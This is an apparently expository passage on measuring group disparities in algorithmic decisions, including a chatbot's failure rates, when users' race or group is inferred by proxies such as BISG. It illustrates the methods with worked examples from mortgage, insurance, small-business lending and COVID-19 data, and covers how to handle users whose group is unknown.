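Auditors of algorithms, unlike researchers studying voters or taxpayers, may be able to obtain every input that affected a decision. Users with identical inputs have the same chance of each decision whatever their group, so the covariance of group and decision among such users is zero. If the group probabilities take all of those inputs into account, the weighted estimator therefore converges on the true gap. McCartan and colleagues point out this case, which holds even if the model's decisions are partly random.

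A chatbot's inputs include the message, the earlier conversation and any stored information about the user. To use these inputs when estimating group probabilities, the auditor has to train a classifier on users whose group is recorded. If the classifier uses only surnames while the chatbot responds to the text, weighting by the classifier's probabilities can still give a biased estimate of the disparity.

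The advantage applies to the model's decisions but not generally to its errors. Suppose two users ask a chatbot when the next football game is, and both receive the date of an American football game. The answer is wrong for the one who meant soccer. If members of A mean soccer more often, group and error are related even among users with identical inputs. An auditor can therefore use these probabilities to compare how often the chatbot refuses requests from each group, but generally not how often it answers them incorrectly, unless the inputs fully determine the right answer, as in an arithmetic problem.

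Adding the model's inputs to the information used to infer group probabilities can also violate the exclusion restriction that the linear estimator needs. Message text may help a classifier infer a user's group, but it also reflects how hard the question is, which directly affects whether the model fails. The resulting error can be large. In Kurbucz's analysis of the Adult data, a classifier inferred race from information that included occupation, family relationship and capital gains, and the outcome was high income. For one weighted combination of the racial gaps, the linear estimate was −0.58, while the estimate using recorded race was −0.08. Occupation and capital gains predict income within every racial group, so the linear estimator attributed some of their effect to race.

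An auditor may therefore need two sets of probabilities. The auditor would use probabilities based on all the model's inputs in the weighted estimator to compare decisions between groups, and probabilities based on surnames alone in the linear estimator or BIRDiE to compare errors.

### Adding the outcome to the probability

An auditor who has recorded groups for some users can also use the outcome to help infer the group. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues call this adding context in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). BIRDiE's probabilities also depend on the outcome, but BIRDiE derives them from the exclusion restriction, whereas Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues learn them from people whose race is on record.

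Suppose a large validation sample shows that, among chatbot users labeled A, 87.3% of those who received failed answers belong to A, compared with 75.3% of those who did not. Among users labeled B, the shares belonging to A are 16.0% and 7.8%. Weighting users by these probabilities gives failure rates of 20% for A and 10% for B. If failure depended only on the label, 77.4% of users labeled A and 8.7% of users labeled B would belong to A, regardless of the outcome, and weighting would still give the correct rates. The auditor does not have to choose between the two independence assumptions, because the sample shows how group and outcome are related.

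Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues require only "mean consistency", meaning that among users with a given outcome, the average probability must equal the group's true share. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated for every kind of user. For the chatbot, the averages must be 46.2% among users with failed answers and 27.6% among everyone else. Bayes' rule then converts these shares into outcome rates, as in quantification.

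One of their methods modifies BISG. For each combination of place and outcome, it adds the number of people recorded in each racial group to scaled-down census counts for that place. Suppose a neighborhood has 1,000 White and 500 Black residents in the census, and the auditor scales these down to 10 and 5. If the recorded sample includes 5 White and 10 Black rejected applicants from that neighborhood, the combined counts are 15 and 15, so a rejected applicant there has a starting probability of 50% for each group. The method then updates this probability using the applicant's surname, assuming that surname is independent of place and outcome within each group. If the sample has nobody with a given place and outcome, the starting probability comes from the census counts alone.

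Another method trains a classifier on the recorded sample, with existing race probabilities, the outcome and other information as inputs. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested it on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states, using income, loan amount, approval, the reason for any denial and race probabilities based on census tract. Its estimated approval rates were closer to the true ones than those from weighted BISG for all four racial groups they compared. The modified BISG was also more accurate than the standard version on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, where it estimated party membership by race almost perfectly.

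The researchers suggest that a small amount of demographic data could be enough, but they tested their methods with a large amount. They trained the mortgage classifier on 70% of the applications, or about a million people of known race, and the voter model on about 100,000 people. Anyone with recorded demographics for that many people would not need to infer anyone's group. The tests do not show how well the methods work with data on a few hundred people.

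### Error rates for a given correct answer

Some audits compare errors only among cases with the same correct answer. For example, an auditor may measure how often the chatbot fails users whose requests it should have answered, leaving out requests it should have refused. A false positive rate likewise counts only cases where the correct answer is "no".

Elzayn and colleagues extend both estimators to such rates. The auditor keeps only the users who meet the condition and applies the same weighted or linear formula to them. The group probabilities must be calibrated among these users, so the auditor may need to adjust the probabilities first.

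Suppose that 60% of group A's requests and 90% of group B's deserved an answer, and that the classifier's error rates and each group's failure rate are the same for these requests as for the rest. Among users whose requests deserved an answer, 70% of those labeled A and 6% of those labeled B belong to A, compared with 77% and 9% among all users. The linear estimator gives the correct gap of 10 points if it uses the probabilities for users whose requests deserved an answer, but 9.3 points if it uses those for all users.

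An auditor can also use BIRDiE by treating each combination of correct answer and result as a separate outcome, estimating how common each combination is in each group, and dividing to get the error rates. This requires surname to be unrelated to both the correct answer and the result once group, place and covariates are known. In their early North Carolina study, McCartan and colleagues used this approach to estimate party registration separately for people who did and did not vote in 2020. The total variation distance, which is an upper limit on the error in any probability calculated from the estimates, was 5 percentage points for BIRDiE, 15 for labeling and 20 for weighting.

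Conditioning the group probabilities on the correct answer also lets auditors use weighting to measure some of a model's errors. When a model makes yes-or-no decisions and the correct answer is "no", an error is a decision of "yes". If the group probabilities account for both the correct answer and all the model's inputs, users who match on these have the same chance of an error whatever their group. The weighted estimator is then consistent for the gap in false positive rates. To estimate these probabilities, the auditor needs a sample that records each user's group, the model's inputs and the correct answer.

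## When inference errors depend on the outcome

The matrix correction, the linear estimator and BIRDiE all assume that, within each true group, inference errors are independent of the outcome. This assumption fails when something other than the group, such as dialect, neighborhood or surname, affects both how the system treats users and how the classifier labels them.

### A correction that makes the estimate worse

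Suppose a moderation filter in the chatbot mistakes some features of a dialect for abuse and refuses to answer. Half of group A's 3,000 members write in this dialect. The chatbot fails for 35% of them and for 5% of A's other members, which makes 525 + 75 = 600 failures, as before.

The auditor infers groups from the text of users' messages. The classifier recognizes all the dialect writers as members of A but only 60% of A's other members. It therefore labels 1,500 + 900 = 2,400 of A's members correctly, which is still 80%.

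The classifier has no information about which answers failed, but it correctly labels 95% of group A's members who received failed answers and only 76.25% of A's other members, because most of those who received failed answers write in dialect. It mislabels 10% of group B's members as A, whether or not their answers failed.

| True group | Answer | Users | Labeled A | Labeled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
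| A | Failed | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| A | Did not fail | 2,400 | 1,830 | 570 |
| B | Failed | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| B | Did not fail | 6,300 | 630 | 5,670 |

Of the 3,100 users labeled A, 640 (20.6%) received failed answers, compared with 660 (9.6%) of the 6,900 labeled B. The apparent gap is 11.1 points, which is close to the true 10. But the overall misclassification matrix is the same as before, so an auditor who knows only the matrix would apply the usual correction:

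F(A) = (0.9 × 640 − 0.1 × 660) / 0.7 = 729

F(B) = (0.8 × 660 − 0.2 × 640) / 0.7 = 571.

These counts give failure rates of 24.3% and 8.2%, and a gap of 16.1 points. The correction increases the error from 1.1 points to 6.1.

The raw labels gave a gap close to the true one because two errors nearly canceled. Mixing the groups alone would shrink the gap to 6.9 points, but the extra failures among the recognized members of A raise it to 11.1. The correction divides the whole gap by 0.69 to undo the shrinkage, which also magnifies the part caused by the extra failures.

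The linear estimator also gives 16.1 points, and the weighted estimator gives 7.8. To get the right answer, the auditor needs separate error rates for users with failed answers. The matrix with 95% and 10% has a determinant of 0.85, so F(A) = (0.9 × 640 − 0.1 × 660) / 0.85 = 600.

### How errors come to depend on outcomes

In the dialect example, the problem arises because the chatbot and the classifier both respond to the same text. Addresses cause the same problem in lending and insurance, even if the system uses only something that varies with address, such as income.

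In the mortgage data that Chen and colleagues studied, thresholded labels exaggerated the Black and Hispanic gaps in approval rates, while the weighted estimator understated them. Differences between neighborhoods inflated the thresholded gaps, and the weighted estimator missed differences in approval rates between neighbors of different races.

Outcomes can also vary with the proxy within a group. Broad racial categories combine people of different national origins, and surnames correlate with origin. McCartan and colleagues give the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a high income and live in the eastern United States.

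Such differences can make a gap look larger or smaller, depending on whether the users a system serves badly have surnames that are easy to classify. BISG will usually identify someone named Nguyen as Asian, but many Filipino Americans have Spanish surnames, such as Santos, and it will often classify them as Hispanic. If a chatbot answers Vietnamese speakers badly, its failures among Asian users will be concentrated among those BISG classifies correctly, which will tend to make the gap between Asian users and others look larger. The gap will tend to look smaller if the chatbot instead answers Tagalog speakers badly, because many of the Asian users it fails will be misclassified.

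Sometimes the name itself changes how people are treated. McCartan and colleagues point out that surname would affect turnout directly if political campaigns used it to decide which voters to mobilize. In hiring, experimenters have sent out applications that differ only in the applicant's first name. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) describes such studies as the most rigorous evidence of racial discrimination in the social sciences. A résumé screener that learned to discriminate by name in the same way would treat two Black applicants differently if only one had a distinctively Black name. A name-based method would also be more likely to label the applicant with the distinctively Black name correctly.

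With a chatbot, the outcome can change the proxy. Users who write in a dialect may switch to standard English after the chatbot refuses to answer them. Suppose the classifier therefore recognizes only 65% of A's members with failed answers and 83.75% of the rest, which is still 80% overall. The gap computed from the labels would then be 2.7 points, and the matrix correction would raise it only to 3.9. Other users may respond to a failed answer by writing several more messages, which gives the classifier more text and may make them easier to recognize.

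An auditor can reduce this feedback by inferring groups only from the first message of each conversation, which the user wrote before seeing a reply. This does not help if users have learned from earlier conversations to write differently, and it does not solve the shared-input problem.

### People who live outside their group's usual areas

Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, applied BISG to the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, using surname, census tract and party registration, and gave each voter the most probable label. BISG mislabeled about a third of Black voters in each state. It mislabeled about half of those in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of those in the richest tracts. It mislabeled White voters most often in the poorest tracts.

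These errors arise because many Black and White Americans share surnames such as Brown and Johnson. For people with these names, BISG relies mainly on the neighborhood, so it tends to mislabel those whose race differs from that of most of their neighbors. Errors for Hispanic voters rose less with income because their surnames are more distinctive. BISG is also particularly error-prone for minority women, who are more likely than men to change their surnames when they marry, sometimes taking the name of a spouse of another race.

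If richer people get better outcomes, labeling removes many of the people with the best outcomes from the Black group. In North Carolina, the median tract income was $48,435 for voters who reported being Black and $41,193 for those labeled Black.

The effect on estimated turnout in the 2016 election was much larger:

| Method | White turnout | Black turnout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 62.9% | 58.6% | 4.3 points |
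| BISG | 69.1% | 38.7% | 30.3 points |
| BISG with random forest | 64.1% | 55.5% | 8.6 points |

Part of this exaggeration comes from how Argyle and Barber calculated turnout. They divided the number of voters with each label by the Census Bureau's estimate of eligible citizens in that group, so every Black voter whom BISG missed lowered the estimate of Black turnout. Their error rates imply that BISG labeled about 17% too few registered voters as Black, which alone would reduce the estimate to about 49%. The rest of the shortfall probably reflects which voters BISG missed, since it does worst for minority voters in politically active areas. An auditor who uses the same labels for the numerator and the denominator would avoid the first problem but not the second.

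The random forest in the table is a machine-learning model that adjusts the BISG probabilities using age, sex, party, campaign donations and neighborhood characteristics. Argyle and Barber trained it on Florida voters, giving extra weight to the smaller groups, and then applied it to North Carolina. There, it reduced the share of Black voters missed from 34.1% to 27.1%. An auditor who trains such a model needs recorded race for some population and must assume the same relationships hold among the service's users. The added variables may also violate the exclusion restriction that the linear estimator needs.

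### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured how much of a proxy's error comes from mixing groups and how much from errors that depend on the outcome. They linked 1.85 million licensed drivers in the North Carolina voter file, all from the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, to car insurance premiums from a price-comparison website.

The website gives average monthly premiums by ZIP code, age and sex for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit, minimum coverage and a 2017 Honda Accord. Two voters of the same age and sex can therefore have different premiums only if they live in different ZIP codes. ZIP code also helps determine the race label, which was the group with the highest BIFSG probability.

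The researchers calculated each group's gap with White voters in three ways. First, they compared average premiums by reported race. Second, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race and compared the results by label. This isolates mixing, because everyone of the same reported race then has the same premium, whatever their label. Third, they compared the original premiums by label. The table gives the gaps in dollars per month.

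| Group compared with White voters | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |
| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 |

For Black voters, the mixing of groups through mislabeling reduces the gap by $0.94. White voters have the lowest average premium, so those wrongly labeled Black lower the average for that label, while Black voters wrongly labeled White raise the average for the White label. Using the original premiums then adds $1.71, leaving the gap 29% too large.

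The increase comes from where the mislabeled people live. BIFSG is more likely to label people Black if they live in ZIP codes with many Black residents, where premiums are higher. White voters mislabeled as Black therefore pay more than the average White voter, so they lower the average premium for the Black label less than the mixing calculation assumes. The Black voters whom BIFSG misses tend to live in whiter ZIP codes with lower premiums. Their absence raises the average for the Black label, and they raise the average for the White label only slightly.

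For Hispanic and Asian voters, location had a smaller effect than mixing, and the labels understated the gap. This may be because the inference depends less on ZIP code when surnames are distinctive.

Adjusting for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the exaggeration for Black voters. The adjusted Black-White gap was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by inferred label, which is 31% too large. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the adjusted gaps by inferred label were within about 5% of those by reported race, so an auditor who checked the method only on those two groups would have missed the problem.

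Xin and colleagues also compared how many people in each ZIP code were labeled as belonging to each group with how many reported belonging to it. The labels undercounted Black voters by an average of 541 per ZIP code. But for every 100 Black voters above the number that the statewide share would imply, the labeled count rose by 22 relative to the true count. (The paper defines this difference with the opposite sign, but its group totals match the regression results only with the sign used here.) After accounting for racial makeup, income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining errors were still related to premiums.

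The premiums are averages for one type of driver, not what these voters paid. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit, so location probably explains less of their variation, and the exaggeration in an actual insurer's data could be smaller.

In 2023, Colorado published a draft rule that would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race with BIFSG and regress underwriting decisions and premiums on the inferred labels. If they found a statistically significant gap above a set size, insurers would have had to run further tests on individual variables. If the inferred labels had errors like those in North Carolina, the regression could flag an acceptable gap for one group and miss an unacceptable gap for another.

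### Small-business loans

Greenwald and colleagues found the opposite result for Black applicants in small-business lending. They studied applications from 2017 to 2019 through Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each application to several lenders. Lendio had no record of race, so the researchers matched about 12,000 applicants to their LinkedIn photographs and classified them as Black or non-Black with an image model and manual checks. In a separate set of loans with self-reported race, the classifications correlated with the self-reports at 0.87.

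The comparison is therefore with perceived race rather than the true group as defined here. It also covers only a small share of Lendio's applicants, because most could not be matched reliably to a photograph.

Lenders approved 6.2% of applications from Black applicants and 8.5% of those from others, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. With BISG labels, the measured gap was 1.3 points.

| Race from photograph | BISG label | Approval rate |
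|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 5.6% |
| Black | Non-Black | 6.7% |
| Non-Black | Black | 8.7% |
| Non-Black | Non-Black | 8.5% |

The group that BISG labeled Black left out Black applicants with an approval rate of 6.7% and included non-Black applicants with a rate of 8.7%, so lenders appeared to approve Black applicants more often than they did. The study drew each label at random from the BISG probabilities, so an applicant with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labeled Black. On average, this gives the same result as the weighted estimator, which Fisher and colleagues identify as the source of the understatement.

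Errors depended on the outcome here too. Among Black applicants, those BISG identified as Black had lower approval rates than those it missed. The approval rates in the table imply that mixing alone would have reduced the gap to about 1 point, and this dependence raised it to 1.3. The two effects worked in opposite directions, as they did in North Carolina, but mixing had the larger effect.

In the separate set of loans with self-reported race, the Black borrowers whom BISG recognized also differed from those it missed. Among borrowers who were Black according to either their photograph or BISG, those with a postgraduate degree were 5 percentage points more likely than others to be missed by BISG, and those living in an area with an above-median Black share were 27 points less likely.

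Greenwald and colleagues also consider how the audit itself could make inference errors depend on the outcome. A lender that knows regulators will use BISG can improve its measured record by approving more applicants with high BISG probabilities of being Black, whatever their actual race. In their model, unconstrained lenders would approve 9.0% of non-Black applicants and 4.6% of Black applicants. If regulators required equal approval rates as measured by BISG, the measured rate would be 8.1% for both groups, but the actual rates would be 8.2% for non-Black applicants and 7.2% for Black applicants.

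The Lendio data give this theory limited support. It predicts that applicants with higher BISG probabilities will have higher approval rates than others of the same race, but the Black applicants whom BISG identified as Black had lower approval rates than those it did not. Differences in income and education could be hiding the predicted effect. A chatbot company that knew which proxy its auditors used would have the same incentive to tune its system to do well on that proxy.

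### Checking a validation sample

The most direct check is to compare error rates by outcome among users whose group is on record. In the dialect example, a random sample of 200 members of A would contain about 40 with failed answers. The classifier would correctly classify about 38 of these, or 95%, and about 122 of the other 160, or 76%. The standard error of this 19-point difference is about 5 points, so an auditor would usually detect the problem with a sample of this size. The auditor should make the same comparison for group B.

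Smaller differences are harder to find and can still matter. Suppose the classifier recognizes 85% of A's members with failed answers and 78.75% of the rest. The matrix correction would give a gap of 12 points instead of 10. But at the usual 5% significance level, a test on 200 members of A would detect the difference in recognition rates only about one time in six. To detect it four times out of five, the auditor would need about 1,700 members. A nonsignificant result in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that errors are nondifferential, and the auditor should also report the confidence interval for the difference.

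If the audit uses group probabilities instead of labels, the auditor can use the sample to estimate the covariances in the error formulas for the weighted and linear estimators. Researchers studying US tax audits have used the signs of these covariances to bound a racial gap.

The sample also has to represent the users in the audit. If people who received failed answers are less willing to report their group, those who do may be unusually easy or hard to classify.

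### Checking residuals by surname origin

An auditor without recorded groups can still test for one likely violation of the exclusion restriction. McCartan and colleagues did this for their estimates of party registration in North Carolina. They sorted most surnames into nine categories by origin, using names and birthplaces from the 1930 census and a list of about 3,000 Asian surnames. If surname has no effect on party registration once race and location are fixed, the errors in BIRDiE's predictions should be unrelated to these categories.

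Many of the correlations were statistically significant, but most were only about 0.01. Voters with surnames such as Smith, Williams and Brown, for example, were slightly less likely to register as Democrats than BIRDiE predicted. The researchers then refitted the model so that registration rates could differ between surname groups. This model needs only the weaker assumption that surname has no effect within each group. The estimated rates changed by 1.0 point on average and 3.6 points at most, while the racial disparities were about 10 to 40 points.

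A small change after refitting is reassuring but does not show that an estimate is accurate. BIRDiE's estimate of the Black-White gap in Democratic registration was almost 6 points too low, even though refitting barely changed the results. Inaccurate BISG probabilities could explain that error, and refitting does not test for them.

Residuals also don't show some effects of names. Suppose a résumé screener's rejection rate rises steadily with the share of a surname's holders who are Black, and is 10 points higher for a surname held only by Black people than for one held by none. Suppose also that race has no other effect. The rejection rate is then a straight-line function of the group probability, so the linear estimator fits the data perfectly and leaves no pattern in the residuals. It estimates a gap of 10 points, but the true gap is smaller because some Black applicants have surnames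 held mostly by White people, and some White applicants have surnames held mostly by Black people. With probabilities as informative as those in the original chatbot example, the true gap would be 4.8 points.

### Changing the proxies

An auditor can also repeat the estimate with different proxies. If the chatbot's auditor inferred groups from billing surnames, and those surnames had no relation to dialect, the matrix correction would give 10 points, compared with 16.1 when groups are inferred from message text. At least one set of assumptions must then be wrong, and to judge which, the auditor has to consider what the chatbot responds to. The chatbot reads the messages and never receives the surnames, which favors the lower estimate.

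Comparing estimates from two proxies is informative only if the proxies differ in how they could be related to the outcome. Replacing BISG with STRATA changes the error rates, but Chalavadi and colleagues report that STRATA, like BISG, uses the address, and adds neighborhood income. If location affects the outcome directly, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction.

A new proxy can also appear to improve an audit for the wrong reason. When Greenwald and colleagues added first names to BISG, the inferred labels predicted loan approval better. Most of the improvement came from non-Black applicants who were labeled Black and had low approval rates. The researchers suggest that these applicants' first names were associated with lower socioeconomic status. The larger measured gap was therefore not evidence that the new labels identified Black applicants more accurately.

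### Trying a range of error rates

When no validation sample is available, the auditor can calculate how the result would change under different assumptions about the errors. In the dialect example, the auditor observes 1,300 failures, of which 640 are among users labeled A. Write a* for the share of A's members with failed answers who are labeled A, and b* for the same share in group B. Then

F(A) = (640 − 1,300 × b*) / (a* − b*),

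and the remaining failures belong to B. The table gives the resulting gap in points, keeping the overall error rates, and therefore the group sizes of 3,000 and 7,000, fixed.

| a* | b* = 5% | b* = 10% | b* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23.6 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| 80% | 17.9 | 16.1 | 14.0 |
| 90% | 13.6 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| 95% | 11.9 | 10.0 | 7.9 |

The ordinary matrix correction corresponds to 80% and 10%, and the true rates are 95% and 10%. Group A fares worse in every cell, but the largest gap is three times the smallest. Even if the classifier recognized every member of A with a failed answer, it would have to label at least 27% of B's members with failed answers as A for the gap to disappear.

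The table does not show which rates are plausible. If the auditor knows that the moderation filter reacts to dialect, values of a* above 80% are more likely than lower ones. If users change how they write after a refusal, the lower values become plausible too. Auditors should use reasons like these to choose the range before they calculate the gaps, because choosing it afterward could let them make the disparity look two or three times as large.

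## Users left in the "unknown" group

Most audits leave some users unassigned. In the chatbot example, suppose the auditor knows the true group of 8,000 of the 10,000 users and has no group for the other 2,000.

| | Users | Failed answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known members of A | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Known members of B | 6,000 | 600 | 10% |
| Unknown | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |

The unknown group consists of 1,000 members of A, with 200 failures, and 1,000 members of B, with 100 failures, so the true gap is still 10 points. The auditor cannot see this breakdown. Their estimate can be 10 points, 8 points or a range that includes zero, depending on what they do with these 2,000 people.

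### How users become unknown

Some users have no usable proxy because their surname is missing from the census table or the operator never collected a name. Unlisted surnames are more common among Asian Americans than among White Americans, so this kind of missingness depends on the group. Missingness can also depend on the outcome. If the operator has names only for paying customers, and the free plan runs on a weaker model, unknown users will get more failed answers than known users of the same group.

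Other users have proxies, but none of their group probabilities exceeds the audit's threshold. The proxies alone determine which users these are, so the auditor knows exactly what the missingness depends on. Excluding these users is harmless only if outcomes within a group don't vary with the proxies, and in the mortgage data they did. The auditor also chooses to treat them as unknown, since their probabilities are still available. Chen and colleagues proposed the weighted estimator partly to avoid discarding such users.

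Some users decline to state their group. Members of one group may be more likely to decline than others, and so may users who received failed answers. The audit's own data can't show how strong these effects are.

The last kind of unknown user has an identity outside the audit's categories. If an audit compares only women and men, and a user has reported being nonbinary, the auditor knows the user's group but has no category for it. Assigning the user to either category would replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so the methods below for allocating or imputing a group don't apply. The auditor should report such users under the group they gave, even if there are too few of them to estimate a rate precisely.

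An auditor who puts everyone into a single "unknown" total loses these distinctions, so it's worth recording the reason for each user.

### Dropping them or keeping them as a stratum

If the auditor drops the unknown users, the estimated gap is 20% − 10% = 10 points, which is correct. Epidemiologists call this a complete-case analysis. It gives the right answer if, within each true group, unknown users fail as often as known ones:

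P(Y = 1 | G, unknown) = P(Y = 1 | G, known).

The measured gap between groups can be correct even if one group's users are more likely to end up unknown. In the example, a third of A and a seventh of B are unknown, and the gap is unaffected. However, leaving out unknown users does change the group shares and the overall failure rate. Among known users, A's share is 25% instead of 30%, and the overall failure rate is 12.5% instead of 13%.

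The table cannot confirm the condition. If the unknown members of A had received 250 of the 300 failed answers, the table would look the same, but the true gap would be 12.4 points. If they had received only 100, the true gap would be 5.2 points.

A survey designer who finds records with no region in a sampling frame can put them in a separate stratum. This keeps the totals right without any assumption about where the records belong. For the chatbot, the stratified formula gives

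0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 13%,

which is the correct overall failure rate. But the unknown stratum is not a domain that anyone wanted to know about, because no user would name "unknown" as their group. A reader who subtracts B's row from A's gets the same 10 points as before and relies on the same assumption. The advantage is that the reader can see how many people the comparison leaves out and how the system served them.

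### Allocating them to the groups

Demographers often distribute deaths with no recorded age across age groups in proportion to the deaths whose age is known. An auditor who does the same with the chatbot's users assigns 25% of the unknown users and their failures to group A and 75% to group B. A gains 500 users and 75 failures, and B gains 1,500 users and 225 failures. The failure rate becomes 475 / 2,500 = 19% for A and 825 / 7,500 = 11% for B, so the gap shrinks to 8 points.

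This method assumes that unknown users have the same mix of groups as known users, and that both groups fail equally often among unknown users. Both assumptions are false in the example, and the one about failure rates causes the error. If the auditor learned that the correct mix is half and half, each group would gain 1,000 users and 150 failures, and the gap would be 18.3% − 10.7% = 7.6 points. Correcting the mix makes the estimate slightly worse because it puts more users with a 15% failure rate into A.

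Weighting by group probability has the same weakness. If every unknown user has a calibrated 50% probability of belonging to A, the weighted estimate is also 7.6 points. Weighting assumes that group and failure are unrelated among users with the same proxies. It does better than a fixed split only when the probabilities vary among unknown users and the failure rate varies with them. Where the exclusion restriction is credible, the linear estimator or BIRDiE can use every user's probability, including those of users below the threshold.

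A cruder option is to assign all unknown users to the largest group. *Alternative Methods for Grouping Race and Ethnicity to Monitor COVID-19 Outcomes* examines a version that counts everyone without a recorded ethnicity as non-Hispanic. Analysts use it more often when few records lack ethnicity and other information supports the choice. In the COVID-19 data, 35% of case records and 32% of vaccination records lacked ethnicity. With so many missing, according to the paper, the assumption could understate some disparities and exaggerate others. Assigning all of the chatbot's unknown users to B would raise B's failure rate to 11.25% and reduce the gap to 8.8 points.

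Survey organizations face a related problem when they calculate response rates. Suppose a survey has 600 interviews, 300 refusals and 100 addresses where nobody ever answered, some of which may be empty houses. The response rate is 60% if all 100 addresses were eligible and 67% if none were. Organizations often estimate the share that was eligible and report a figure between the two.

An unknown chatbot user similarly has unknown eligibility for group A. Counting all unknown users as members gives A a failure rate of 700 / 4,000 = 17.5%, and counting none gives 20%. But A's true rate could be anywhere from 10.8% to 30.4%, depending on which unknown users belong to it. The survey figures did mark the limits of what was possible, because an address where nobody answered cannot contain an interview and so can affect only the denominator. An unknown user may have received a failed answer, and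 so can also affect the numerator.

### Imputing the group from the outcome

Proportional allocation shrinks the gap because it assigns unknown users to groups without regard to whether their answers failed. Among known users, group A accounts for 40% of those with failed answers (400 of 1,000) and 22.9% of the rest (1,600 of 7,000). An auditor can instead apply the first percentage to unknown users with failed answers and the second to the other unknown users. Group A then gains 120 users with failed answers and 389 without, and the estimated gap is 20.7% − 10.4% = 10.3 points.

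The assumption is that among users with the same outcome, the unknown ones have the same mix of groups as the known ones:

P(G = A | Y, unknown) = P(G = A | Y, known).

Imputing unknown users' groups from the outcome relies on a different assumption than dropping those users, and sometimes a better one. Suppose the true failure rates are 20% for group A and 10% for group B, and that in both groups, half of the users with failed answers withhold their group, but only a tenth of the others do. Among users whose group is known, the failure rates are 12.2% for A and 5.8% for B, so dropping the rest gives a gap of 6.4 points. Imputing from the outcome gives the true gap of exactly 10 points, because users with the same outcome are equally likely to withhold their group whether they belong to A or B.

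In the main example, the imputation is slightly off because A is overrepresented among the unknown users. It assigns 509 of them to A, but the true number is 1,000. If the auditor knows from outside sources that A has 3,000 members, they can get the right total by multiplying each unknown user's odds of belonging to A by 3. The share assigned to A then rises from 40% to 66.7% among unknown users with failed answers, and from 22.9% to 47.1% among the others. These shares match the hidden true values, and the gap is 10 points.

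This adjusted version makes the weaker assumption that the odds ratio between group and failure is the same among unknown users as among known ones. In the example, it is 2.25 in both. Whether a user's group is unknown may then depend on both the group and the outcome, as long as the two effects multiply. The method fails if, say, failed answers make members of A less willing to state their group but not members of B.

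Imputing each person's group once and then treating it as recorded would make the confidence interval too narrow. Multiple imputation avoids this by drawing each unknown user's group at random from the estimated probabilities, calculating the gap, and repeating the process m times. The auditor reports the average gap, with variance

W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where W is the average of the usual sampling variances and B is the variance of the gap between repetitions. In the chatbot example, the random draws alone would move the gap by about 0.4 points in a typical repetition. A full version also redraws the 40% and the 22.9% each time, because they are estimates too. None of this covers the possibility that unknown users differ from known ones in some way the model leaves out.

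### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate every gap that the data allow. Let k be the number of unknown users who belong to A, and f the number of those who received a failed answer. Then

gap = (400 + f) / (2,000 + k) − (900 − f) / (8,000 − k).

The number of members of A with a failed answer, f, can be anything from 0 to 300, and the number without one, k − f, can be anything from 0 to 1,700.

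The gap is largest if the only unknown users in A are the 300 with failed answers. The failure rates are then 700 / 2,300 = 30.4% for A and 600 / 7,700 = 7.8% for the other group, a gap of 22.6 points. The gap is lowest if A includes the other 1,700 unknown users and none of the 300. The rates are then 400 / 3,700 = 10.8% for A and 900 / 6,300 = 14.3% for the other group, a gap of −3.5 points. Because the gap could be positive or negative, the auditor cannot tell which group fares worse without further information.

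Knowing that A has 3,000 members fixes k at 1,000 and narrows the range of possible gaps. If all 300 failures in the unknown group belong to A, the gap is 23.3% − 8.6% = 14.8 points. If none do, it is 13.3% − 12.9% = 0.5 points. Group A now has the higher failure rate in every case, though the gap may be very small.

These ranges are much narrower than they would be if nobody's group were known, because the group assignments of 80% of the users are fixed. The table compares the ranges with the single estimates.

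| Treatment of unknown users | What it assumes about them | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Within each group, they fail as often as known users | 10.0 points |
| Assign all to B | None belong to A | 8.8 points |
| Allocate by known shares | 25% belong to A, and both groups fail equally often | 8.0 points |
| Weight by a 50% probability | Half belong to A, and both groups fail equally often | 7.6 points |
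| Impute from the outcome | For each outcome, the mix of groups is the same as among known users | 10.3 points |
| Impute, matching A's total | The odds ratio is the same as among known users | 10.0 points |
| Bound | Nothing | −3.5 to 22.6 points |
| Bound, using A's total | Only that A has 3,000 members | 0.5 to 14.8 points |

Dropping the unknown users works well here only because the example meets the condition that method requires. In other cases, the most trustworthy single estimate depends on why the users' groups are unknown. Dropping them is suitable when the cause is a random fault in the records, while imputing their groups from the outcome is more credible when failed answers discourage people from stating their group.

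### Missing race in COVID-19 records

*Measuring the missing* (Labgold, Hamid and colleagues, 2020) studied 19,637 coronavirus cases reported between February and August 2020 in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes Atlanta. About 36% of the records lacked race and ethnicity.

The researchers used BISG, with surname and census block group, to impute a group for every patient, then checked the results against the patients whose race was on record. Among these patients, the imputed group matched the record for 93% of those imputed as Black, 84% of those imputed as Hispanic, and only 55% of those imputed as White. About a third of those imputed as White were recorded as Black. The researchers then randomly reassigned the imputed groups according to these percentages, repeating this 100,000 times to measure the uncertainty. Without this reassignment, imputation would have counted too many White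 cases and too few Black ones.

The table gives infections per 1,000 residents.

| Group | Rate, dropping unknowns | Rate, including unknowns | Gap with White, dropping | Gap with White, including |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.7 | 13 | | |
| Black | 16 | 23 | 7.9 | 10 |
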